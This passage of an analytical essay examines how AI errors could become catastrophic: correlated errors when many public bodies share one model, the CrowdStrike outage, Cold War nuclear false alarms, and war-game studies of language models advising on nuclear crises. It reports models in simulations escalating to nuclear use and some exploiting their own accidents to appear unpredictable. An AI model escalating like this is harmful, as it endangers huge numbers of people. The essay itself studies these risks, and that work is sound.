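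Judged only by their combined death toll, targeting errors are a severe harm but fall well short of a global catastrophe. Gaza's health ministry has counted more than 70,000 deaths in the war there from all attacks, not only mistaken ones, which is less than 1% of ten million.

The calculation counts only the people each error kills and leaves out how others respond. A missile that hits the wrong building may kill another country's soldiers or diplomats and bring that country into the war. The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade set off violent protests at American missions in China, but the two governments repaired relations within months. The same mistake might have ended differently under less patient leaders or during a crisis over Taiwan. A single error between nuclear powers could outweigh every row in the table. Minab is weak evidence about this risk either way, because the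 war had already begun when the missile hit.

The arithmetic also assumes a fixed number of strikes, but better software may increase it. Suppose a new system halves the error rate, from 2% to 1%, and makes planning so quick and cheap that a government orders 3,000 strikes instead of 1,000. The number of errors then rises from 20 to 30, so more people die by mistake even though each strike is safer. Albergotti raises a version of this worry, that automation could lead to deadly errors at scale even if it proved more precise than people.

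The largest effect of this kind would be on the decision to go to war. A leader who believes that software can find 1,000 targets in days and keep civilian deaths low may attack where a predecessor would have negotiated. No one has shown that Maven had this effect on the decision to attack Iran. If it did, the deaths at Minab would be a small part of the resulting harm, most of which would come from strikes that hit their intended targets.

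## Many public bodies relying on the same model

The targeting table multiplied the number of decisions by an error rate, which gives the expected number of errors but not how far the actual number might differ from it. The two differ very little when errors are independent. But if many public bodies rely on the same model, one fault can affect all their decisions at once, which makes the total much harder to predict.

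### Why the total becomes unpredictable

Suppose officials make n decisions, and each has a probability p of being wrong. They should expect np errors whether or not the errors coincide. Correlation changes the variance, which measures how widely the total varies. If r is the correlation between errors in any two decisions, then:

Variance of the number of errors = n p(1−p) [1 + (n−1) r]

Each decision adds p(1−p) to the variance on its own, plus r times that amount for each of the n−1 other decisions. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is roughly how far the actual total typically is from the expected total.

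A million decisions a year with a 1% error rate would produce 10,000 errors on average. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 100, so almost every year will have between 9,700 and 10,300 errors. If the correlation between errors in any two decisions is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 31,500. Even a correlation of 0.001, which would be very hard to notice in a small sample, raises it to about 3,150, because each decision is correlated with 999,999 others.

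Since the number of errors can't fall below zero, a standard deviation three times the average means that the system usually works well and occasionally fails badly. For example, an agency might make no errors for ten years and 110,000 in the eleventh, which averages 10,000 a year and corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1.

The total over eleven years is the same as if the agency had made 10,000 errors every year, but the effect on appeals is different. A tribunal that can hear 15,000 appeals a year could keep up with the steady rate, but it would need more than seven years to clear the backlog from the bad year. It could take even longer, because ministers might reasonably have cut the tribunal's staff during the ten good years.

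### When every office refuses the same person

Correlation can also concentrate errors on the same people. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. They show that this can do harm even when the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms take turns hiring the highest-ranked remaining candidate. Each can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires whoever is next on the same list, so it is exposed to the same ranking mistakes as the first. A separate ranking would give it a fresh assessment. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly mild conditions, both firms can have good reason to adopt an algorithm that is more accurate than human judgement,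 even though they would make better hires overall if each relied on its own human judgement.

They prove that such a loss can happen, but not that it is large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. The mechanism also depends on firms competing for the same candidates. Benefit offices don't compete for claimants, so the result has little bearing on benefit decisions.

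The more relevant concern is that every system might fail the same person. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if failures were independent. In the earlier example, all three agencies would fail one applicant in 8,000 if their errors were independent. If they actually failed one in 800, the measure would be 10.

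The researchers trained models on American census data to predict whether people had a job, whether they had health insurance, and how their income compared with the poverty line. They trained the models either on the same people's records or on separate samples. Using the same records generally increased the number of people whom every model misjudged. Average error rates hardly changed, so an agency that checked only its own accuracy would have missed the problem.

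A foundation model is a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks. Sharing one had mixed effects. In the image experiments, models built on a shared foundation model failed the same people less often than models trained from scratch. Products built on the same large model therefore may not all fail in the same way.

Evidence from real decisions comes mainly from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) draws on records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all used the vendor pymetrics, which scores applicants on how they play online games. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% received a negative recommendation every time, more than expected by chance. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had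 been independent.

The same study's human baseline is an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies. The rate of universal rejection was very close to what independent decisions would produce. Applicants therefore seem to get something closer to a fresh chance with each employer when the employers don't share a vendor. A rejection isn't necessarily an error, though, and some of the 4% may have suited none of the jobs.

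In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that critics exaggerate the danger of exclusion. If 100 candidates apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without work whether the employers share one algorithm or each use their own, though sharing one may change which ten.

This reply works well for jobs but much less well for welfare. Hedden and Raghavan accept that more people would succeed under separate algorithms if every firm hired anyone above a fixed score, but they set that case aside because it assumes extra jobs. Many benefits do work this way, because the state owes them to everyone who qualifies. If three benefit offices share a model, more people can lose all three benefits without anyone else gaining. The argument applies better to social housing, where the number of homes is fixed and somebody gets each one whichever model ranks the applicants.

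### Would different suppliers make different mistakes?

Governments could avoid relying on one model by buying from several companies, but those models may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

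Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If each employer had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would have got none. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably unsuitable, so part of that gap comes from the models correctly ranking the same people low.

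The table draws on five later papers, all from 2026, that measure how closely errors match across models: *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim), *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, *Hidden Clones* and *Response drift across frontier large language models*. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they match perfectly.

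| Task | Models compared | Error correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting events | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.77 | *The Oracle's Fingerprint* |
| Rough numerical estimates | Different small models | 0.59 | *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* |
| Choosing the better of two answers | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | Hossain and colleagues |
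| Questions about images | Models from different families | 0.53 | *Hidden Clones* |
| A set of 62 tasks | Claude and Gemini | 0.12 | *Response drift across frontier large language models* |

The last row is an important exception, although eight other models in the same paper correlated with one another at 0.90. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, so people apparently share blind spots too, but fewer of them. None of these papers tested decisions about welfare or detention, where the figures could be higher or lower.

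These correlations matter most when an agency uses one model to check another. Suppose each model alone gets 5% of approve-or-refuse decisions wrong. When the first is wrong, the chance that the second is also wrong is p + r(1−p), where p is the error rate and r is the correlation between the two models' errors. If the errors are independent, this chance is 5%, so the second model catches 95% of the first one's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.12 it catches about 84%, and with a correlation of 0.56 only about 42%.

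Adding models to a panel helps less when their errors are correlated. To estimate how many independent models would carry the same information as a panel, Hossain and colleagues divide the number of models, n, by 1 + (n−1)r, the bracketed term in the variance formula. Their main panel of ten, built from five small open models, carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.56, a panel of any size would carry less information than two independent models. Combining strong models with weaker ones made the panel's errors more independent, but in one test its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest models alone.

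Average correlations can also understate how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. Every model failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, whereas the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2.3%. That result rests on 17 problems, and a few errors in the answer key could produce the same pattern. If the result holds up, buying from twenty suppliers would still leave some cases that every model gets wrong.

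### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, which runs deep inside Windows to detect attacks. More than 8 million machines began restarting repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Microsoft estimated that this was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but CrowdStrike's customers included many airlines, hospitals and public agencies.

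The main cause was that one part of CrowdStrike's software expected 21 inputs but another supplied only 20, The Hacker News (2024) reported. Earlier updates had never needed the twenty-first input, so CrowdStrike's tests missed the problem. When the July update tried to read that input, Windows crashed.

Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Many family doctors in England lost access to patient records, emergency call centres failed in several American states, and the US Social Security Administration closed its local offices for the day. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. That estimate, which leaves out public bodies, smaller firms and the rest of the world, is more than five times the financial threshold in California's SB 53, but well short of the $10 trillion that Bostrom and Cirkovic clearly count as a global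 catastrophe.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of Windows sensors were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. Machines running Linux or macOS never used the faulty file, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage*, so organisations with a mixture of systems could keep some machines running.

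The outage spread worldwide within minutes and caused almost perfectly correlated failures, yet most organisations recovered within days. They could still reach CrowdStrike, they knew something had broken, and most could do some of their work on paper.

### Errors that look like ordinary decisions

Poor judgement in a model is harder to notice than a computer crash, because the model keeps issuing decisions in the usual format. Suppose an update leads a model to treat gaps in a medical record as evidence that somebody is fit to work. If only one region uses the model, its refusal rate will rise above its neighbours' and an official may ask why. If every region uses it, the rates will rise together, so comparing them will show nothing unusual.

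Gradual release is a standard defence against faulty updates, and CrowdStrike adopted it for this kind of file after the outage. A company sends the update to a few customers first and stops if their machines crash. Gradual release would catch the faulty medical judgement only if somebody checked whether the first few hundred decisions were correct, which takes much longer than noticing a crash.

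Reading the decisions may not be enough to catch errors either. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models without internet access. The best chose the right answer to 90.5% of multiple-choice questions, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness when it wrote its own answers. These answers usually sounded relevant, but only about half the legal rules the models cited were correct. A clerk who isn't an expert could easily miss the errors.

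Hedden and Raghavan, however, argue that monoculture might make discrimination easier to detect. If one algorithm determines every outcome, an auditor can test that algorithm instead of working out how dozens of them interact. Discrimination should also be easier to correct, because one correction changes every future decision. Robodebt, which ended with a single test case, gives this some support.

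So a shared fault may take longer to notice but less time to fix. Which effect matters more depends largely on whether anyone looks for faults before victims complain. A state could have experienced staff decide a random sample of cases without seeing the model's recommendation, then compare the results. This would take some staff time, but it would restore the independent comparison that is lost when every public body uses the same model. Fixing the model wouldn't repair past decisions, however, and the Dutch redress agency has shown how long repairing them can take.

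### How concentrated is government use?

Public bodies shared tools long before language models existed, and many American courts already use COMPAS or the PSA to score risk. But one supplier's general language model can do many more kinds of work, such as drafting a tribunal's decision.

American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). In August 2025 the government signed purchasing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that gave every federal agency access to their models, as *Buy, Build, or Let the Vendor Decide* explains. By summer 2026, FedScoop reported that millions of federal employees had been using the three companies' products under these deals.

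Using three suppliers is better than using one, but the research on shared errors suggests that their errors won't be independent. Hiring also depends on a few companies. According to the 2026 hiring study, eight of the ten largest federal agencies used algorithms from a single vendor, HireVue, in May 2023.

Courts can come to depend on one supplier without signing a contract with it. Manrique and colleagues cite an official survey of 3,152 employees of Colombia's judiciary, about a third of whom had used AI, most commonly ChatGPT. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) warns that legal bodies that adopt the same system become vulnerable to correlated failures, even if that system is the most accurate one available. Courts could become vulnerable in the same way if their staff individually choose the most popular product.

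Still, these figures are a poor guide to how many high-stakes decisions depend on the same model. The federal inventory counts a coding assistant and a tool for assessing disability claims as one use each, however many people each affects. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* notes that agencies report only what they can share publicly, which leaves out much of the military and intelligence work. According to IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, the Defense Department accounts for 98.9% of the potential value of federal AI contracts, but that figure doesn't show whether the money is going to one supplier or to hundreds.

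A more useful inventory would record which model and version each agency uses, what share of its decisions the model influences, and which body hears the appeals. Officials could then identify which agencies a single faulty update would affect.

### Correlation and permanence

Correlation makes very bad years more likely, but the variance formula doesn't account for how long the damage lasts. The number of people harmed can't exceed the number of decisions made before somebody stops the system. In the eleven-year example, even if all 110,000 people lost their benefits in the same month, the state could restore the payments once it found the fault. Some people might have died or lost their homes by then, which would be a severe harm, but society as a whole could recover.

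Recovering from an error depends on other institutions, which might share the fault. Suppose a benefits agency and the tribunal that reviews its decisions use the same model. If the model misapplies a rule, the agency wrongly refuses a claim and the tribunal's software recommends dismissing the appeal. The ministry might then use the same model to summarise complaints and conclude that the refusals were correct. Sharing a model would then delay correction as well as increase the number of errors.

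An error shared by many public bodies could still be corrected. A judge could read the statute herself, a journalist could interview people who had lost their benefits, and voters could remove the government. The error would become permanent only if all of these checks failed for a long time. A shared model might weaken each check a little, especially if journalists and lawyers relied on it too, but the studies of correlated errors don't show that this has happened. Those studies also can't establish whether failures would spread between the economy, politics and the military, which would require an argument about how institutions depend on one another.

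Shared errors are more worrying when a decision can't be reversed. Two rival governments might consult models from different companies that both overestimate how hostile foreign states are. Each would then treat the other's precautions as preparations for an attack, and its response would seem to confirm the other's fears. Another model might make the same mistake if asked for a second opinion, and the governments might have only hours to discover it.

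## Nuclear false alarms and language models in simulated nuclear crises

Officials who receive a warning of nuclear attack have minutes to find out whether it is false. A missile launched from Soviet territory would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast would have taken less. Robert Gates, a White House aide in the late 1970s who later ran the CIA, wrote that the president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Both superpowers received false warnings during the Cold War. None of these involved AI, but they are the best evidence of what stops a false warning from starting a war, and therefore of which safeguards AI could weaken.

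### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. NORAD is the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled US bombers and land-based missiles.

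Software for testing NORAD's computers had simulated a Soviet attack, and its output somehow reached the live displays. The press heard that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion and notes that NORAD's commander later admitted nobody could reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request failed for lack of money.

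The false data ran for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that no attack was under way, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* says it took six minutes, and that officials stood down because satellite data had not confirmed an attack. During the alarm, ten fighters took off, as did the president's nuclear command aircraft, without him on board.

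The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, read about the incident and wrote to President Carter that "there should be no errors in such matters". The Americans replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the reply insulting. He wrote privately that such alerts were not rare and that his colleagues' complacency about them disturbed him.

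### June 1980: a faulty chip

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the communication lines worked. Each message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In June 1980 a 46-cent chip apparently failed in the equipment that prepared these messages, replacing some of the zeros with twos. A message that should have reported 000 missiles might report 002 or 200.

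*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, the report of an investigation by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes a false alert on 3 June. At about 2:26 a.m., Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. The display cleared, then showed missiles coming from Soviet territory. Later the Pentagon's command post received a different warning.

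Within minutes, officers at every command post concluded that the data were false. The numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and they differed between command posts. Most importantly, the satellites and one of the radar systems also sent data to each command post without going through NORAD's computers, and those direct feeds showed no missiles. The faulty chip could corrupt NORAD's messages but could not affect these feeds.

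It happened again on 6 June, while NORAD was running the same equipment to find the fault. Some bomber crews started their engines again, but officers contained the alarm at a lower level than before, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). NORAD then changed the format of the test messages and installed a display that let its staff see what it was sending to the other command posts, which they previously couldn't. GAO, Congress's audit office, later put the cost of fixing the chip, the test procedures and the test facility at more than $16 million.

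The 1980 fault may also explain a famous false alarm described by Gates. He wrote that a military assistant, William Odom, woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call the president, Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dated the incident to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. The later date seems more likely because 2,200 is the kind of number that a chip turning zeros into twos would produce, though 250 isn't.

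Most alarms never got nearly so far. Hart and Goldwater counted how often each level of the system met to assess a possible attack between January 1979 and June 1980:

| Meeting | Who took part | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conference | Duty officers | 3,703 |
| Missile display conference on a possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 147 |
| Threat assessment conference | More senior officials, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
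| Missile attack conference | All senior officials, including the president | 0 |

Two of the four threat assessments began with errors inside NORAD's computers. The other two began with real objects, a falling rocket body and a missile from a Soviet training launch that seemed to be heading towards the United States.

### September 1983: a Soviet officer's guess

On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that an American first strike would have used far more than five missiles, that he didn't fully trust the new system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Investigators concluded that the satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

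Much of this account comes from interviews that Petrov gave after the Cold War, and Moscow has released far less about it than Washington has about its own alarms. If Petrov's account is right, his judgement mattered more than any officer's did in June 1980. Radars could detect a missile only later in its flight, so the lack of a radar detection was weak evidence when he had to decide. The Americans in 1980 could check a second feed covering the same moments as the first.

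Relations were also much worse in 1983. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. In 1990 a presidential intelligence board concluded that the United States might have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger" in 1983, according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). Historians still disagree about this wider scare, and Simon Miles contends that Soviet leaders never seriously expected a NATO attack that autumn.

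### How close did they come?

Hart and Goldwater flatly denied that the June 1980 alarms had brought the United States close to nuclear war. They argued that people evaluated the data at every step and that only people could order a response. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, told Carter that more false alerts were possible but that human safeguards left "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken".

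Congress's auditors at GAO were more worried than the senators. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) concluded that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", and in 1985 the office testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Neither statement necessarily contradicts the senators, because bombers could take off too early, or Soviet leaders could panic at the sight of them, without anybody in Washington ordering a launch.

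According to the National Security Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan objects that the same errors might have had worse results during Soviet missile tests or a political crisis, when officers would have been readier to believe them. Sagan also argues that officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes to avoid admitting that the warning system was badly designed. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, worried that the United States had weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation when, in the late 1970s, it adopted an option to launch its missiles while an attack was still on its way.

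Odom shared this worry in 1979, when he argued that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to justify launching missiles on their evidence, according to the National Security Archive (2019). After a false alarm about a submarine missile off Oregon, he told Brzezinski that it had made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*.

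The disagreement is mostly about what would have happened if a false alarm had come at a more dangerous time, which archives can't settle. The documents support the senators' view of June 1980, when several people had good evidence against the warning and nobody was expecting a war. They can't show that officers would have been as sceptical in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. The risk also depended on how Soviet officers reacted. Journalists asked the Pentagon whether those officers, seeing American bombers prepare for take-off, might have raised their own alert and started a chain reaction. An unnamed official could say only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

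### From one false alarm to a famine

A leader who believes a false warning may launch his missiles to avoid losing them in the supposed attack. The other side then detects a real attack and retaliates. If enough cities burn, soot could rise into the stratosphere, above the rain that would normally wash it out. It would block some sunlight for years, and harvests would fail even in countries outside the war. The original error might be a few wrong digits on a screen, but it would pass the test of spread more completely than any error in a welfare office.

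In *Nature Food* in 2022, Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated that more than 5 billion people could die after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, mostly from hunger. That is 500 times Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold for a clear global catastrophe. They estimated that more than 2 billion could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan.

Critics mainly dispute how much soot would stay in the atmosphere. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, led by Jon Reisner, simulated the fires from a small nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot would stay low enough for rain to remove it. Robock and others replied that the team had modelled an area with too little fuel. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, later found that the result depends heavily on how much fuel a city contains. The disagreement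 is therefore partly about how densely built the targets are and partly about whether modern cities would burn as Hiroshima did.

The estimate also depends on how survivors behave. Xia and colleagues assumed that international food trade would stop, that farmers wouldn't switch to hardier crops, and that people wouldn't turn to unusual foods such as seaweed. Survivors would have strong reasons to adapt, but they might lack the fuel, seeds and functioning governments they needed.

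These objections matter more to whether such a war would be an existential catastrophe than to whether it would be a global one. Even without famine, the war between the United States and Russia that Xia and colleagues modeled would kill about 360 million people directly. If the famine estimate is roughly right, nearly 3 billion people would still be alive, and Ord's guess that humanity would survive doesn't seem unreasonable. It is much harder to tell whether the survivors could rebuild, and the death toll alone isn't enough to judge that.

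### How a small yearly chance adds up

A danger that is unlikely in any one year can be likely over a century. Let p be the chance of an accidental nuclear war in a year, and assume that it stays the same and that each year is independent of the others. The chance of getting through one year is 1−p, so the chance of getting through n years is (1−p)^n. The chance of at least one war in that time is therefore:

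1 − (1−p)^n

| Yearly chance | Chance of at least one war in 100 years | Chance of 80 years without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 10% | 92% |
| 1% | About 63% | 45% |
| 5% | More than 99% | Under 2% |

These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates, because nobody knows the true yearly chance of nuclear war. As the last column shows, going about 80 years without one since 1945 would be very surprising if the chance were 5% a year, unsurprising at 1%, and expected at 0.1%. The record therefore does little to show whether 1% or 0.1% is closer to the truth.

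Assuming the same risk of war every year is also unrealistic. A century with 99 safe years and one crisis year, in which war had a 10% chance, would be about as dangerous as a century with a 0.1% chance every year. If the risk is concentrated in that way, a safeguard that works well in quiet years but badly in a crisis would do very little to reduce it.

AI could raise or lower the yearly chance that a false alarm leads to nuclear war. That chance is roughly the number of serious false alarms in a year times the chance that any one of them leads to war. The four threat assessments in Hart and Goldwater's eighteen months come to about 2.7 a year. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of leading to war, an invented figure, the yearly chance would be 0.027%, and the chance over a century would be about 2.6%. If better software halves the number of false alarms, but officers trust the remaining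 ones more and each becomes three times as likely to lead to war, the yearly chance rises by half. This excess trust is called automation bias, and here it would result from a real improvement in the software.

### Language models as national leaders

If governments use language models in a crisis, the models may also influence how leaders interpret a warning and which responses they consider. Researchers have begun to study this with war games. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented countries and found that most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found that the models could be more aggressive. Those models are now several generations old, so the two studies are mainly of historical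 interest.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) describes a more elaborate game. Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games, totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intended action, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time.

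The models chose from an escalation ladder, an idea Payne took from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Its 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a score, but the models saw only written descriptions. A score of 125 meant nuclear threats and alerts, 450 meant the use of battlefield (tactical) nuclear weapons, 850 meant a threat to attack the enemy's homeland, and 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war.

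At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The rates for each model were:

| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use or higher | Reached a strategic nuclear threat or higher | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages in the last column are based on only 14 cases per model. Each model played 12 games against its rivals and both sides of one game against itself, so 7% is one case and 14% is two.

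GPT-5.2's two cases of all-out war both resulted from Payne's accident rule, which gave a nuclear action a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more extreme. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and, in the other, an expanded nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited" to military targets. Payne sometimes writes in his footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but his main text is clear that it did not. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, in one case.

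In a real war, GPT-5.2's two cases would count as errors in the ordinary sense, because nobody intended the outcome. But the model had already chosen a position so dangerous that one accident was enough to produce that outcome. The rule also kept the accident secret from the opponent, who saw only the more extreme action and had to guess whether it was deliberate. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and some models tried to take advantage of their own accidents. One reasoned that its opponent might now think it unpredictable, which would be useful.

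GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference. Even so, a model that has behaved cautiously in tests without a deadline may not do so when a missile warning leaves it four minutes.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When models de-escalated, they only reduced the level of violence. Nuclear threats didn't work well, since opponents responded to nuclear actions by de-escalating only 25% of the time.

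The rules of the game explain some of this. The side that escalated further on a turn gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Mutual destruction ended a game only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. A player who understood these rules had good reason to escalate, so it is hard to tell from Payne's design whether a model is reckless about nuclear war or just good at the game. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

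### The same question, five times

In August, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) published a much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and gave them to eight models from American and Chinese developers. They varied which country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the pressure. They asked every version five times, shuffling the order of the answer choices, and collected about 380,000 responses.

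About half of the scenarios were crises in which the model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. Each model recommended threatening or using nuclear force in 8% to 23% of its answers to these scenarios. The rate was lowest for ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, and highest for GLM, from another Chinese developer. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats. Every model recommended using nuclear force in under 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

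The models often changed their answers when given the same prompt again. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts, with individual models ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once couldn't tell whether the recommendation was stable, but could easily check by asking again. Consistent answers aren't necessarily safe, however, since Gemini was the most consistent model in crises and also recommended nuclear use most often.

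The country being advised mattered more than the added pressure. On average, the models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, while the extra sentences raised the rate by at most about 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling the difference between countries a bias, because some governments do rely more on nuclear threats than others.

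GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, recommending nuclear use in under 2% of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' study but reaching nuclear use in 64% of its games in Payne's. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2% chance on each turn would compound to about 28% over a game, which explains part of the gap. The rest presumably comes from the opponents, the deadlines and the rewards for escalation. Both rates depend on the test setup, so a defence ministry deciding whether to buy GPT-5.2 could not treat either as a fixed property of the model.

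### What the games leave out

Neither study involved a real leader taking advice from a model. Payne's models made the decisions themselves, and Jensen and colleagues' models answered a multiple-choice question with no information about how the answer would be used. A real president would also hear from generals, diplomats and allies, could reject the model's suggestion, and would probably be frightened. Payne suggests that fear may have helped keep people from using nuclear weapons since 1945, and that models may lack it.

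Jensen and colleagues also collected no answers from people, so a nuclear-option rate of 23% might be higher or lower than that of human experts facing the same scenarios. They left experts out partly because experts disagree so much that the study would have needed a great many of them. Without a human baseline, the results can show that the models differ from each other, but not that any of them would make a crisis more dangerous.

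For the question of error, the games' most serious omission is false alarms. Payne's accidents are real attacks that nobody intended, and Jensen and colleagues' scenarios don't require the model to judge whether a warning is true. Their benchmark also has no option to request more information. That step was decisive in June 1980, when officers looked at the direct sensor feeds and called NORAD before anyone considered a response. A model that recommended a nuclear threat in 20% of crises might still be better than a more restrained model at noticing that a warning made no sense.

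### Promises to keep humans in control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised, in varying terms, that people will always make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. They are the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. Israel, which has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and North Korea have made no such promise. Presidents Biden and Xi made the promise jointly in November 2024. These promises are political statements rather than treaty obligations, and other states have no obvious way to check that a government is keeping its promise.

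The promises do rule out the simplest danger, a machine that launches missiles by itself. In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed a partly automated system called Perimeter, which could carry out a retaliatory strike if nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory and the leadership no longer answered. A few officers in a bunker would still have had to send the launch orders, so even Perimeter might satisfy a loosely worded promise of human control.

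A government could keep its promise about the final decision and still use AI in the steps before it, such as judging whether a satellite has detected a launch, summarising intelligence about the enemy's intentions, or drafting the options that a president chooses from. A president with five minutes to decide can't redo any of that work. At Minab, people approved every strike, but how well they could judge each one depended on the information they had.

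AI could help in these roles. In June 1980, a program that compared every feed would have immediately detected that NORAD's messages conflicted with the satellite data. In 1983, one trained on enough images might have recognised sunlight on clouds. A model could also remind a frightened official of less drastic options, or of how many earlier alarms were false.

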